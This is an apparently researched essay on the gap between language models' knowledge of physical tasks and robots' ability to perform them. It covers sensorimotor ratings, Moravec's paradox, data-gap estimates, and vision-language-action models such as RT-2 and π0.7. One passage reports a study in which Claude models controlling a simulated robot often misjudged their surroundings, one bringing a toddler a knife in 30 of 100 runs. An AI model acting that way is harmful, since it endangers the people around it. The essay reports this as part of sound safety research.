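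The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agree with one another. For seven dimensions with no direct link to a sense or body part, such as how pleasant a word is, they found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in only four of 24 comparisons for the six senses (the usual five plus sensations from inside the body) and two of 20 for five parts of the body. All six of these sense and body results came from GPT-4. An earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports that GPT-4's ratings for actions of the foot and leg correlated with people's at 0.58, compared with more than 0.9 for pleasantness.

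GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the dimensions that people associate with vision. The strength of that association accounts for about 70% of the variation in its gains, but only 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images help. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways OpenAI hasn't disclosed, so the matched pairs tested by Yang and colleagues are better evidence about images. The benefit in those pairs was small.

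The results also leave open whether the models lacked the information or just used the rating scales differently from people. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, ask how much sensory experience language already contains. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, report an experiment that suggests it may contain quite a lot. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of English words, and its score on a measure of how similarly the model and people organise concepts rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses raised its score for English words on the body-part dimensions from 0.105 to 0.345. A table of ratings contains no movement, so the model was probably drawing partly on what it had already learned.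 It may also have learned how people tend to fill in such scales.

Newer models come closer to people without this extra training. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ratings of 751 nouns. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models generally did better. Only six of the 14 dimensions were sensory or motor, so the average may hide a weakness in those six. When asked instead for whatever came to mind about abstract words, no model had a correlation with people above 0.37, and the models gave too many word associations and too few feelings.

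All of this evidence is about concepts rather than physical skill. A model could give "screwdriver" exactly the right score for hand movement and still be unable to hold one. Conversely, the autopilot in a cheap drone keeps it balanced without processing any language.

### Continuing a movement as a series of numbers

In 2023, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues tested movement more directly in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*. Language models continue sequences, and a good continuation of numbers sampled from a wave extends the wave. Similarly, if the numbers record the position of a robot's gripper as it sweeps, a good continuation is more sweeping. The researchers gave models from the GPT-3 family a demonstration as a list of whole numbers, then had a robot perform the movements encoded in the models' output. This worked for simple repetitive motions, such as sweeping a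 table, with no training on robot data.

The researchers also tried CartPole, a standard simulated exercise in which a cart must move left and right to keep a pole upright. They gave the model earlier attempts with their scores, ordered from worst to best, and asked it to continue with a higher-scoring one. After repeated rounds, the model found a way to balance the pole through in-context learning, without any change to its parameters. In another test, they replaced the usual symbols in a pattern with tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, and the models could still complete some of the patterns, so at least part of their ability to complete patterns doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

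In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, Kwon, Di Palo and Johns asked GPT-4 for a complete path of gripper positions and rotations for each of 30 everyday tasks, such as wiping a plate with a sponge. The prompt contained no example movements or ready-made skills, and separate vision software supplied the positions of the objects. GPT-4 could produce workable paths for a range of these tasks, so it could turn a word like "wipe" into coordinates.

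These results count against the claim that a model trained on text can only talk about physical action. RT-2 also wrote its motions as strings of numbers, but only after training on robot recordings, which neither of these experiments used. The GPT-3 result is better evidence about text-only models, because GPT-4's training included images. However, neither experiment shows the precision or control of force needed to drive a screw. A sponge can be a centimetre off and still clean the plate, and a list of positions doesn't specify how hard to press. In both experiments, the robot's own controller handled the joints. Mirchandani and colleagues also acknowledged that their method was too slow and expensive for practical use at the time.

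### One description, many movements

The strongest reason to doubt that text is enough is that descriptions are much coarser than movements. A robot arm that receives a seven-number command every 50 milliseconds gets 1,400 numbers in ten seconds, while the instruction "Drive the screw in at the mark" has only seven words. A huge number of movements fit those words, including many that tilt the screw or strip its head, and a learner can't tell the good ones from the bad using the sentence alone. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several answers and isn't enough to determine which is right.

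More text narrows the choice. Geometry rules out postures the arm can't reach, and a handbook rules out the wrong drill. But most of the remaining uncertainty is about this particular board and arm, and the argument seems correct there. A model that had to write out all 1,400 numbers in advance, from the instruction alone, would almost certainly fail.

A robot can instead use feedback to select among the movements that the description allows. Suppose it knows that the centre of the pilot hole lies within a square 10 mm wide, and that the screw's tip will go in if it lands within 1 mm of that centre. One attempt in the middle of the square has about a 3% chance of success. If the robot can sense only whether the tip went in, it can find the hole within 64 attempts by trying points on a grid. If a camera shows the direction and rough size of each miss, so that every correction halves the error,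 three corrections are always enough.

The text still helps a lot here, because it narrows the robot's search to the area near the pencil mark. The same blind search over a whole bench, one metre by half a metre, could take 320,000 attempts. Feedback can come from a model's review of an attempt as well as from a fast controller. Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-4 could use the recorded positions of the objects to detect that a task had failed, and then plan a new path.

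A robot can correct an error only if it can sense the error and survive making it. A camera can't show how firmly a screwdriver bit is gripping, and a robot that has stripped the thread can't try again in the same hole. A drone that tips too far may hit the ground before a slow model produces its first correction.

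## The embodiment gap

The embodiment gap is the difference between explaining a physical task and performing it. For example, a chat model that can explain why screws strip can still strip one when it controls a robot arm. The gap has three parts. The data gap is the shortage of recordings of physical action compared with the enormous amount of text. The body gap arises because a motion that works for one body can fail on another. The feedback gap covers touch and force that a machine can't sense and reactions that come too late.

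*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that five Claude models' written answers were a poor guide to what they did with a simulated robot. The researchers gave the models six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the robot to control. The models were nearly always helpful and safe in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so that rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in a real home.

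The embodiment gap is partly a difference in robots' dimensions. Suppose an arm with two 30 cm links reaches a screw 30 cm from its shoulder by bending its elbow 120 degrees from straight. The same angles on an arm with 35 cm links put the gripper 35 cm from the shoulder, 5 cm past the screw. Inverse kinematics can calculate the correct angles for the new arm if someone has measured it.

Differences between hands are harder to correct. A person can roll a screwdriver between fingers and thumb, but a gripper with two parallel jaws cannot copy the movement. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that engineers developed parallel-jaw grippers in the mid-1960s and that they are still the dominant robot hand. He adds that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

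Human hands also sense far more than robot hands do. A typical force sensor at a robot's wrist measures six values, three for force and three for torque. Brooks cites an estimate that the hairless skin of one human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Chat models also respond slowly, which adds to the problem.

The three gaps make one another worse. For example, a robot without fingertip sensors can't record touch data for training the next robot.

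### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that engineers could fairly easily make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but struggled to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to build elaborate machinery for both, which people use without effort or awareness. Abstract reasoning is very recent, and people are not very good at it, so it is easier for a machine to catch up.

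The pattern has lasted longer than many forecasters expected. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected predictions of when household robots would arrive. In 1983, a Wall Street analyst told *TIME* that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020.

The evolutionary explanation has held up less well. If older skills are harder to engineer, walking should be harder than delicate work with the hands, which evolved much later. Robots have developed in the opposite order. Rivière and Denain, in a review for the research institute Epoch AI, found that robots that navigate are in commercial use, including some that deliver food in several cities, but that robots for most industrial and household tasks are not. Vision is also ancient, yet machine learning has transformed image labelling since 2012.

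The supply of training data fits this history better than evolutionary age does. Large archives of speech, pictures and text already existed. There are few recordings of flying and walking, but robots can practise both in simulators. Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that simulated practice works well for both but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Contact is hard to simulate because friction depends on tiny surface variations, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

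Moravec's examples also leave out tasks that don't fit the paradox, such as keeping a drone level, which a cheap autopilot does well. So the paradox is unreliable as a general law, but it still describes hands working in untidy places. Even there it may be weakening. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model, beat leading VLAs at manipulation, though those VLAs were still far from human dexterity.

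### The 100,000-year data gap

In an editorial for *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced the motion, and the largest such dataset he knew of, recorded by teleoperation, held about one year of data. At that rate, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for a robot as ChatGPT has.

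The editorial doesn't show the conversion from tokens to years, which Goldberg credits to a 2024 post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Round numbers for text alone give a similar result. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, then:

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes, or about 86,000 years.

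This reader never sleeps. Someone who read for eight hours a day would take about 257,000 years.

The comparison looks different with larger collections of robot data. Goldberg mentions that Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. By its own count, the start-up Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data in November 2025 and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

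| Collection | Hours | Years | Years of reading and viewing per year recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's estimate for a vision-language model | 877 million | 100,000 | 1 |
| YouTube, all subjects | 307 million | 35,000 | 3 |
| Generalist AI, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 |
| Ambi Robotics, package sorting | 193,000 | 22 | 4,500 |
| Largest teleoperated dataset in Goldberg's editorial | 8,800 | 1 | 100,000 |

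A dataset of a million hours would still be only 0.1% of Goldberg's total. His figure vividly describes the shortage in 2025, but it is a poor forecast because the time needed to close the gap depends heavily on how fast data collection grows. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist AI would need about 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data, but if it doubled its rate every year, it would get there in the eleventh year.

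It also depends on measuring data by time. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in between five and six tokens a second. At 140 numbers a second, the arm in *Muninn* would take about 3,400 years to receive 15 trillion. That count overstates the robot's data, since each command usually differs little from the one before. Neither hours nor the count of numbers measures how much a learner can get out of a recording.

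Many hours of robot data can also contain little variety. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages in those 22 years, or about seven seconds per package. This data is excellent for training robots to sort packages but much less useful for training them to fold towels. Goldberg says this is also why factories, which run thousands of robots around the clock, save little of their data. Most of those robots repeat the same weld or spot of paint.

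The most doubtful assumption is that robots need as much data as language models do. A 20-year-old has been awake for only roughly 117,000 hours, or 13 years, and has physical skills such as folding a towel. Evolution gave people a head start, but a VLA also gets one from the vision-language model it is built on.

Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually. In the meantime, he wants companies to combine learned policies with "good old-fashioned engineering", which includes inverse kinematics, motion planning and feedback controllers. Robots built this way can start useful work now and record data as they operate. Waymo's robot taxis do this, with people helping remotely when a car meets something unfamiliar. Ambi does it too, so Goldberg has a commercial interest in the argument. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and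 ETH Zurich set out a heated debate among roboticists over whether to collect more data or rely on engineering.

### Brooks on video and touch

Video is by far the largest source of physical action in the table, and some companies are relying on it. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, plans to teach them new skills from first-person video of people. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do jobs such as folding a T-shirt. Goldberg doubts that this will work soon, because software has trouble recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images.

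Brooks thinks it would fail even with perfect tracking, because cameras don't record touch. He points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long to light one. She can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles.

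Brooks also argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models relied on engineers to put the raw signal into a suitable form first. Enthusiasts cite all three as successes of end-to-end learning, in which a network learns the whole path from input to output. Speech software cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits them by frequency, using methods developed for telephone networks. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture, an arrangement based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models start from text already split into tokens.

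People have long been able to record and replay sound and pictures, but they have no similar technology for what a fingertip feels. Brooks concludes that the humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data, and he suspects that they are also training robots to learn the wrong thing. The robots' control policies turn the latest sensor readings directly into an action, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He believes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

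The match videos are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show one person doing one task, and she did light the match. Surgeons are a better counterexample. For most of its history, the da Vinci surgical robot gave them no sense of force, yet they stitched tissue with it while watching a screen. Vision can evidently make up for much of the missing touch in someone who already has the skill. But the surgeons had handled objects all their lives, unlike a network trained on video, so their success doesn't show that a robot can *learn* dexterity by watching.

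A stronger reply is that a robot could learn the order and rough shape of a movement from video of people, then find the right forces by practising with its own sensors. Brooks's argument doesn't rule this out, and he praises research that gathers some of the missing data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built a glove that holds a robot hand about 10 cm from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what it touches, while the wearer feels some of the force at the joints.

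How much touch matters also depends on the job. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses from videos that robots trained on demonstrations are precise to about 1 to 3 cm. Holson thinks this is fine for towels, which a robot can pinch, pull and inspect by camera. It is too imprecise for a pilot hole two millimetres wide, unless the robot can correct its aim as it goes.

Brooks, like Goldberg, has a commercial interest in this debate. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why it bothers when humanoids are about to take over. His argument about touch is sound for robots that learn only from video. It supports his ten-year estimate much less, because that estimate depends on how fast people find other ways to collect the data.

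### Does understanding need a body?

Brooks makes the engineering claim that robots that learn only from video will be clumsy. Some philosophers go further and argue that nothing can *understand* the physical world without a body. Hubert Dreyfus argued for this in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He pointed out that chairs would be no good for sitting if human knees bent backwards like a flamingo's. On his view, people understand chairs by being ready to use them, and no list of facts about chairs can replace that readiness. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch developed a related position in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), a founding work of embodied cognition.

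The argument depends on two premises. The first is that understanding a physical thing is largely a matter of being ready to deal with it. The second is that only a living body, with needs and a stake in what happens, can be ready in this way.

A 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein gives the first premise some support. They raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around the drum, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight, although the passengers recovered after a few days of moving freely.

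Other evidence suggests that understanding an action doesn't require having performed it. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported in 2016 that people born without normal arms could recognise and predict other people's hand actions as well as anyone else. These people had moved the rest of their bodies all their lives, so the result doesn't rule out the weaker view that understanding needs some bodily experience. The kittens' deficit was in guiding movement, which is closer to skill than to understanding.

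The second premise is harder to test. If a body were all an AI lacked, an engineer could give it a robotic one. Dreyfus's defenders can reply that a robot arm doesn't get tired or hungry and has no reason to care whether the shelf stays up, but even if true, this has no obvious bearing on whether the arm can drive the screws. A person or machine can also have understanding or physical ability without the other. A factory robot can weld car bodies without understanding anything, and an engineer who understands screws perfectly may be unable to turn one because their hands are paralysed.

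Language models have made the stronger claim less convincing in one respect. Brooks acknowledges that they became fluent without direct experience of the world, which researchers had long expected them to need. A follower of Dreyfus can answer that fluency isn't understanding, but then the dispute is about what "understanding" means, and a robot's success or failure with a screwdriver won't settle it.

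### What robots can do at work

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates how much paid work robots can already perform. It defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, regardless of how they were built or trained, so robot taxis and factory arms both count. The Korean news article *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) reports that the study covers about 19,000 tasks in 900 US occupations. The researchers weighted the tasks by the time workers spend on them and the number of people in each job.

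They then graded each physical task by how much control over its surroundings a robot needs. At E0, robots can't do the task at all. At E1, they can do it only in a place built for them, such as an assembly line. At E2, they can do it in partly ordered places such as warehouses, and at E3, on streets and in other unpredictable surroundings. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) gives the scale and the results.

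| Grade | Share of physical work |
|---|---|
| E0 | 26.3% |
| E1 | 49.8% |
| E2 and E3 together | 23.9% |

Robots can do about three-quarters of physical work, which is 34% of all working hours in the United States. But for two-thirds of the work they can do, somebody has to rebuild the workplace around the robot. An assembly line, for example, holds each part in a known position, so the robot needs less sensing and a narrower range of movements.

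The total also counts what many specialised machines can do, and no single robot can do most of it. Taxi driving scores highest of any occupation, at 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Anthropic puts general repair, the category closest to driving a screw into a board in someone's house, among the jobs where robots can do little even in highly controlled surroundings.

The figure is much lower when cost is considered, as robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of all job tasks. Packing by hand is one of these tasks. According to El Español, a robot costs $45,400 a year to do it, against $49,000 for a worker. Welding shows why such cases are rare. A robot can make the weld, but welders also move large parts, climb ladders and inspect the result, and automating all of these tasks would cost about five times as much as employing a person. 최 reports that a 20% fall in robot prices would raise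 the competitive share to only 0.8% of working hours.

Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past, the share will take 40 years to reach 10%. By then a robot would cost about 30% of what it does today. Anthropic also finds that the amount of physical work beyond robots' abilities has been shrinking by about 2% a year. At that pace, robots would need about 34 years to learn half of what they can't do now. Both projections extend trends from decades in which engineers programmed most robots by hand, so they would underestimate the pace of change if learned policies spread quickly.

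## How web knowledge transfers to robots trained on demonstrations

Because recordings of robots are scarce, most developers of general-purpose robots build VLAs, which start from a model already trained on text and pictures from the web. They hope for transfer, which means that training on one kind of data improves performance on another.

Transfer can involve meaning or movement. Meaning covers which object an instruction refers to and what the object is for, such as which of six tools on a bench fits a cross-head screw. Movement covers how to grasp the tool, press it into the screw and turn it. The two overlap a little, since knowing that a pan has a handle also suggests where to grip it. But the distinction helps in reading robot experiments, which often report a single success rate that doesn't show which kind of knowledge the robot lacked.

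### How developers build a VLA

Developers start with a vision-language model, which is trained on captioned pictures and questions about them. Its vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside words. The trained model can answer questions such as whether the screwdriver is to the left of the hammer, but it has never produced a command for a robot.

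Next, people record demonstrations, usually by teleoperation. While a person steers the robot through a task, software stores the camera images, joint angles and commands many times a second. At 50 hertz, a one-minute demonstration contains 3,000 time steps. Someone also labels the demonstration with an instruction, such as "clean up the kitchen".

The developers then train the model to imitate the person. At each moment, the model receives the recent observations o and the instruction C and predicts a chunk of upcoming commands. Training raises the average of log π(a | o, C), where π(a | o, C) is the probability the model assigns to a, the chunk of commands the person actually sent. This is nearly the same rule as in pretraining, with robot commands in place of the next word.

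RT-2 writes its commands as tokens by dividing the range of each number into 256 steps and giving each step its own token. If a gripper can shift by up to 10 cm either way in one command, each step covers about 0.8 mm. A language model produces tokens one at a time, and a chunk of 50 commands with seven numbers each would take 350 tokens. A later method called FAST compresses a chunk into fewer tokens.

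Many newer VLAs add a smaller network, called an action expert, that uses flow matching to produce a whole chunk of actions at once. Flow matching addresses a common problem in imitation learning. If half the demonstrators moved the gripper 3 cm left to get around a cup and half moved it 3 cm right, a network trained to minimise squared error will output the average, which sends the gripper straight into the cup.

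In flow matching, the training program mixes each recorded chunk a with random noise ε to get x = (1 − s)ε + s·a, where s is between 0 and 1. The action expert receives x, along with information from the vision-language model, and learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk. When the robot is running, the expert starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in small steps. In a simple example, the chunk is one number, the gripper's sideways shift, and a shift of 3 to the right avoids a cup. If the noise is 0.5, the direction is 2.5, and five steps of 0.5 reach 3. Different noise could lead to −3, a shift to the left that also avoids the cup.

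Training on robot commands can also damage what the model learned from the web. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a way to limit this. The action expert takes the vision-language model's activations as input, but the expert's errors don't change that model's parameters. The vision-language model learns from FAST tokens instead.

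### What RT-2 gained from the web

Google's RT-2 was the first test of this approach at scale. Google trained large vision-language models on both web data and robot demonstrations, then ran about 6,000 trials on real robots. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time with objects, backgrounds or surroundings that were not in the demonstrations, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier Google policy not built on a vision-language model.

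RT-1 was also far smaller than RT-2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the web data. A better check is a version of RT-2 trained on the demonstrations without web pretraining, which did very badly.

RT-2 could also follow instructions that no demonstration had covered, such as moving a banana to "the sum of two plus one", which required the robot to find the right number. It had learned arithmetic and how to read numbers from the web, and how to pick up and move objects from the demonstrations. The developers reported that web training gave the robot no new motions and only let it use the demonstrated ones in new situations. RT-2 is therefore good evidence that robots can use web knowledge to interpret instructions, but it provides no evidence that they can learn new movements from the web.

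### Better labels and pictures of the goal

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, is a much more capable successor to this kind of model. The company ran all the tests described here itself. π0.7 combines Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google with four billion parameters, with an action expert of 860 million. It receives images from up to four cameras and the robot's joint positions. Its inputs don't include force or touch.

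On most of the company's robots, π0.7's action expert plans one second of motion at a time, and the robot carries out the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds before switching to a newer plan. Each plan takes 0.04 to 0.13 seconds to compute on one powerful graphics processor, so π0.7 reacts far faster than a chat model that takes several seconds to answer.

The company's previous models, including π0.5, received little more than a short description of the task, sometimes with the next step, such as "open the fridge door". This works well if all the demonstrations are good, but if the data includes slow and clumsy attempts, the model learns to imitate those too. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a short completion time.

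To test the labels, the researchers sorted their laundry demonstrations by quality and speed. They trained models with and without labels on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations, and on the whole set. The models with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. Without labels, more data could make the model worse.

The labels also let π0.7 learn from the attempts of earlier robots. Physical Intelligence had used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. π0.7 matched them on all three jobs, partly because its training data included recordings of the specialists at work. Performance fell when the researchers left out the recordings of robots working by themselves. Some of its skill therefore comes from other robots' trial and error, rather than from the web or human demonstrations.

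Web knowledge influences π0.7's movements more directly through what the researchers call a world model. This is a separate image generator with 14 billion parameters, already trained on web data, which they trained further on robot recordings and video of people. It draws what the robot's cameras should see once the current step is complete. A picture of the gripper on the fridge handle shows how to grip it, which the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify. The pictures take 1.25 seconds to generate on four graphics processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

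The pictures were critical to π0.7's success in one test, which asked the robot to take food from a microwave and put it in a fridge. The training data contained many recordings of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but the company had collected none of the reverse. The robot could already open both doors and carry a plate, so the pictures mainly helped it avoid repeating the sequence in the recordings.

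### Folding shirts on a different robot

The best evidence that π0.7 can transfer movement comes from folding T-shirts. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on a robot with two light arms. It then tried the task on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier and have different grippers. It had no recordings of these arms folding laundry. With the generated pictures, π0.7 folded the shirt in 80% of attempts.

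For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of the company's most experienced operators to fold a shirt by steering the same arms. The operators averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each had three attempts, with no practice beforehand.

| | Success rate | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with generated pictures | 80% | 85.6% |
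| Experienced operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The match is approximate because, with 30 human attempts, an observed success rate of about 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 63% to 90%. The operators would also probably have improved with practice, so the result shows that π0.7 matches experts' first tries on an awkward machine, not their best work.

π0.7 didn't simply copy the movements it had seen. On the light arms, people usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 came straight down, which suits those arms better. In another task, putting shirts in a bag, the training data showed one arm holding the bag open while the other put the shirt in. π0.7 did the job with a single, taller arm.

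However, the training data included the UR5e arms doing other jobs. π0.7 had to combine a known task with a known robot, and it may have learned the vertical grip from those jobs. The movement also transferred mainly from one robot to another, not from the web. The generated pictures improved the folding considerably, but the image generator had learned from robot recordings as well as web data, so the improvement doesn't show how much the web contributed.

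### The air fryer dispute

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the technical report, describes a harder test. Staff asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had deliberately collected no data on any robot. After a few false starts, the robot completed only part of the task.

The staff then coached the robot with verbal instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", and it did much better. They used the instructions from several coaching sessions to train a second model that gives π0.7 its next step. The robot could then do the task alone about as well as with a live coach, and no one had to record new movements.

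This suggests that π0.7 already had the movements it needed and mostly lacked the plan, which the coach supplied in words. Breaking a task into steps doesn't remove the physical difficulty, though. A robot that completes each of four steps 90% of the time will finish the whole sequence only about 66% of the time, unless it detects and retries failed steps.

Sources disagree about whether the task was new. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings in its own data of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related footage in DROID, a public collection of robot demonstrations. It described these as quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID clip, a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet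 potato.

The Decoder's argument is stronger, because a test of whether a robot can work out a new task is much less convincing if its training data includes almost the same task. But the clip shows a different arm, and π0.7 couldn't do the task unaided, so it wasn't just replaying a recording. Ai and colleagues accept that, with such a large dataset, they can't say for certain which tasks are new. They argue that this makes little practical difference if users can get the behaviour they want by asking for it.

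That is reasonable for someone buying a robot, but it matters for predicting what π0.7 could do with a tool absent from its data. The report gives success rates often above 90% for familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The new tasks included pressing the plunger of a French press and wiping headphones with a cloth. None of them needed the precision or force control of driving a screw.

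### Does a better vision-language model make a better robot?

If web knowledge helps robots, a VLA should improve when its developers start from a better vision-language model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA* by turning nine open models into VLAs the same way. They added a small output network to each, less than 1% of its parameters, and trained every model on the same demonstrations. Each VLA received a single camera image and no joint angles.

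The tests took place in three simulated environments. Calvin sets sequences of five tasks and counts how many the robot completes on average. Simpler measures success at picking up or stacking objects, and Libero at ten longer tasks. These are five of the nine models:

| Starting model | Parameters in the VLA | Calvin (out of 5) | Simpler | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
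| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Paligemma-1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

The Qwen models are the best of the group at answering general questions about pictures, and they also did best on Calvin. In the other two environments, Zhang and colleagues found no apparent relationship between general ability and robot performance. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin but first on Simpler. The largest model had no clear advantage in any environment.

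Some of this variation is probably noise. Simpler involved only 96 attempts per model, so the gap between the top and bottom scores in the table is just 15 attempts. The scores are also each model's best across several settings and stages of training, which can favour lucky runs. Still, the results show that general ability is an unreliable guide to robot performance. Web training still seems to help, because models that learned from the demonstrations alone did very poorly on both Calvin and Simpler.

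To find which part of the model limited the robots' performance, the researchers next froze the vision encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged during robot training. The Calvin score of a Qwen model with seven billion parameters fell from 4.06 to 2.82, and Paligemma-1's fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Freezing the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the language model, made much less difference.

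Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision is the bottleneck and language is less critical. Their evidence is strong for vision but weaker for language, because the only part of the language model they froze was the word embeddings, which are its input layer.

The researchers also tested whether the vision result arose because simulated scenes look unlike the photographs the encoder learned from. They gave one Qwen model extra training in predicting robot commands from real camera images, then built a VLA from it with the encoder frozen. Its success rate on Simpler was 45.7%, compared with 27.6% without the extra training and 28.0% when the extra training changed only the language model. The encoder therefore seems to miss visual details that a robot needs, even in real pictures. For example, a robot needs to know exactly how far its gripper is from a handle to grasp it, but that distance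 isn't needed to describe the scene.

At least for models of this size, training on questions about physical scenes didn't fill this gap. The researchers tried seven kinds of extra training, most of which involved skills that seem useful to a robot, such as pointing to a place in an image, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. One model became about 20% better at pointing, but none of the resulting VLAs did better on Calvin than the original.

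### Writing movements as words

Language may help more if it describes the movements themselves. In most VLAs, the vision-language model learns to predict codes that look nothing like the text it was trained on. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) translates the codes into English. A program adds up the gripper's movement over a short stretch of a demonstration and writes a phrase such as "move forward 5 cm" or "tilt forward 45 degrees", so no human labelling is needed.

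The vision-language model learns to predict these phrases, while an action expert learns the exact commands by flow matching. After training, the robot doesn't need the phrases and only the action expert produces output, so the VLA, called LAP-3B, can run at 25 hertz. The phrases matter because they shape the information the action expert gets from the vision-language model.

Zha and colleagues, from Princeton University and Physical Intelligence, tested LAP-3B on three robot arms that were not in its training data. One was a familiar type of arm with a new gripper and wrist camera, and the other two were entirely different models. Each arm did two simple tasks, such as pulling a tissue from a box or pouring from a bowl, with 20 attempts at each. The conference version of their paper reports that LAP-3B succeeded in 52% of attempts, while existing public VLAs scored zero.

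Most of those VLAs also failed on an arm that was in LAP-3B's training data, so the zero isn't the most useful comparison. For a fairer test, the researchers trained rival versions with the same design and the same demonstrations, changing only how they wrote the movements. LAP-3B had about twice the success rate of the best rival on the new arms, a gain that the researchers round to 30 percentage points. On the familiar arm, it led the two main rivals by about 15 points.

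A likely reason is that "move left 5 cm" means the same thing on any robot arm. The model learns what "left" and "5 cm" mean from web data, and learns from robot data how those words relate to what the cameras show. If so, knowledge of language helps a skill carry over from one robot to another.

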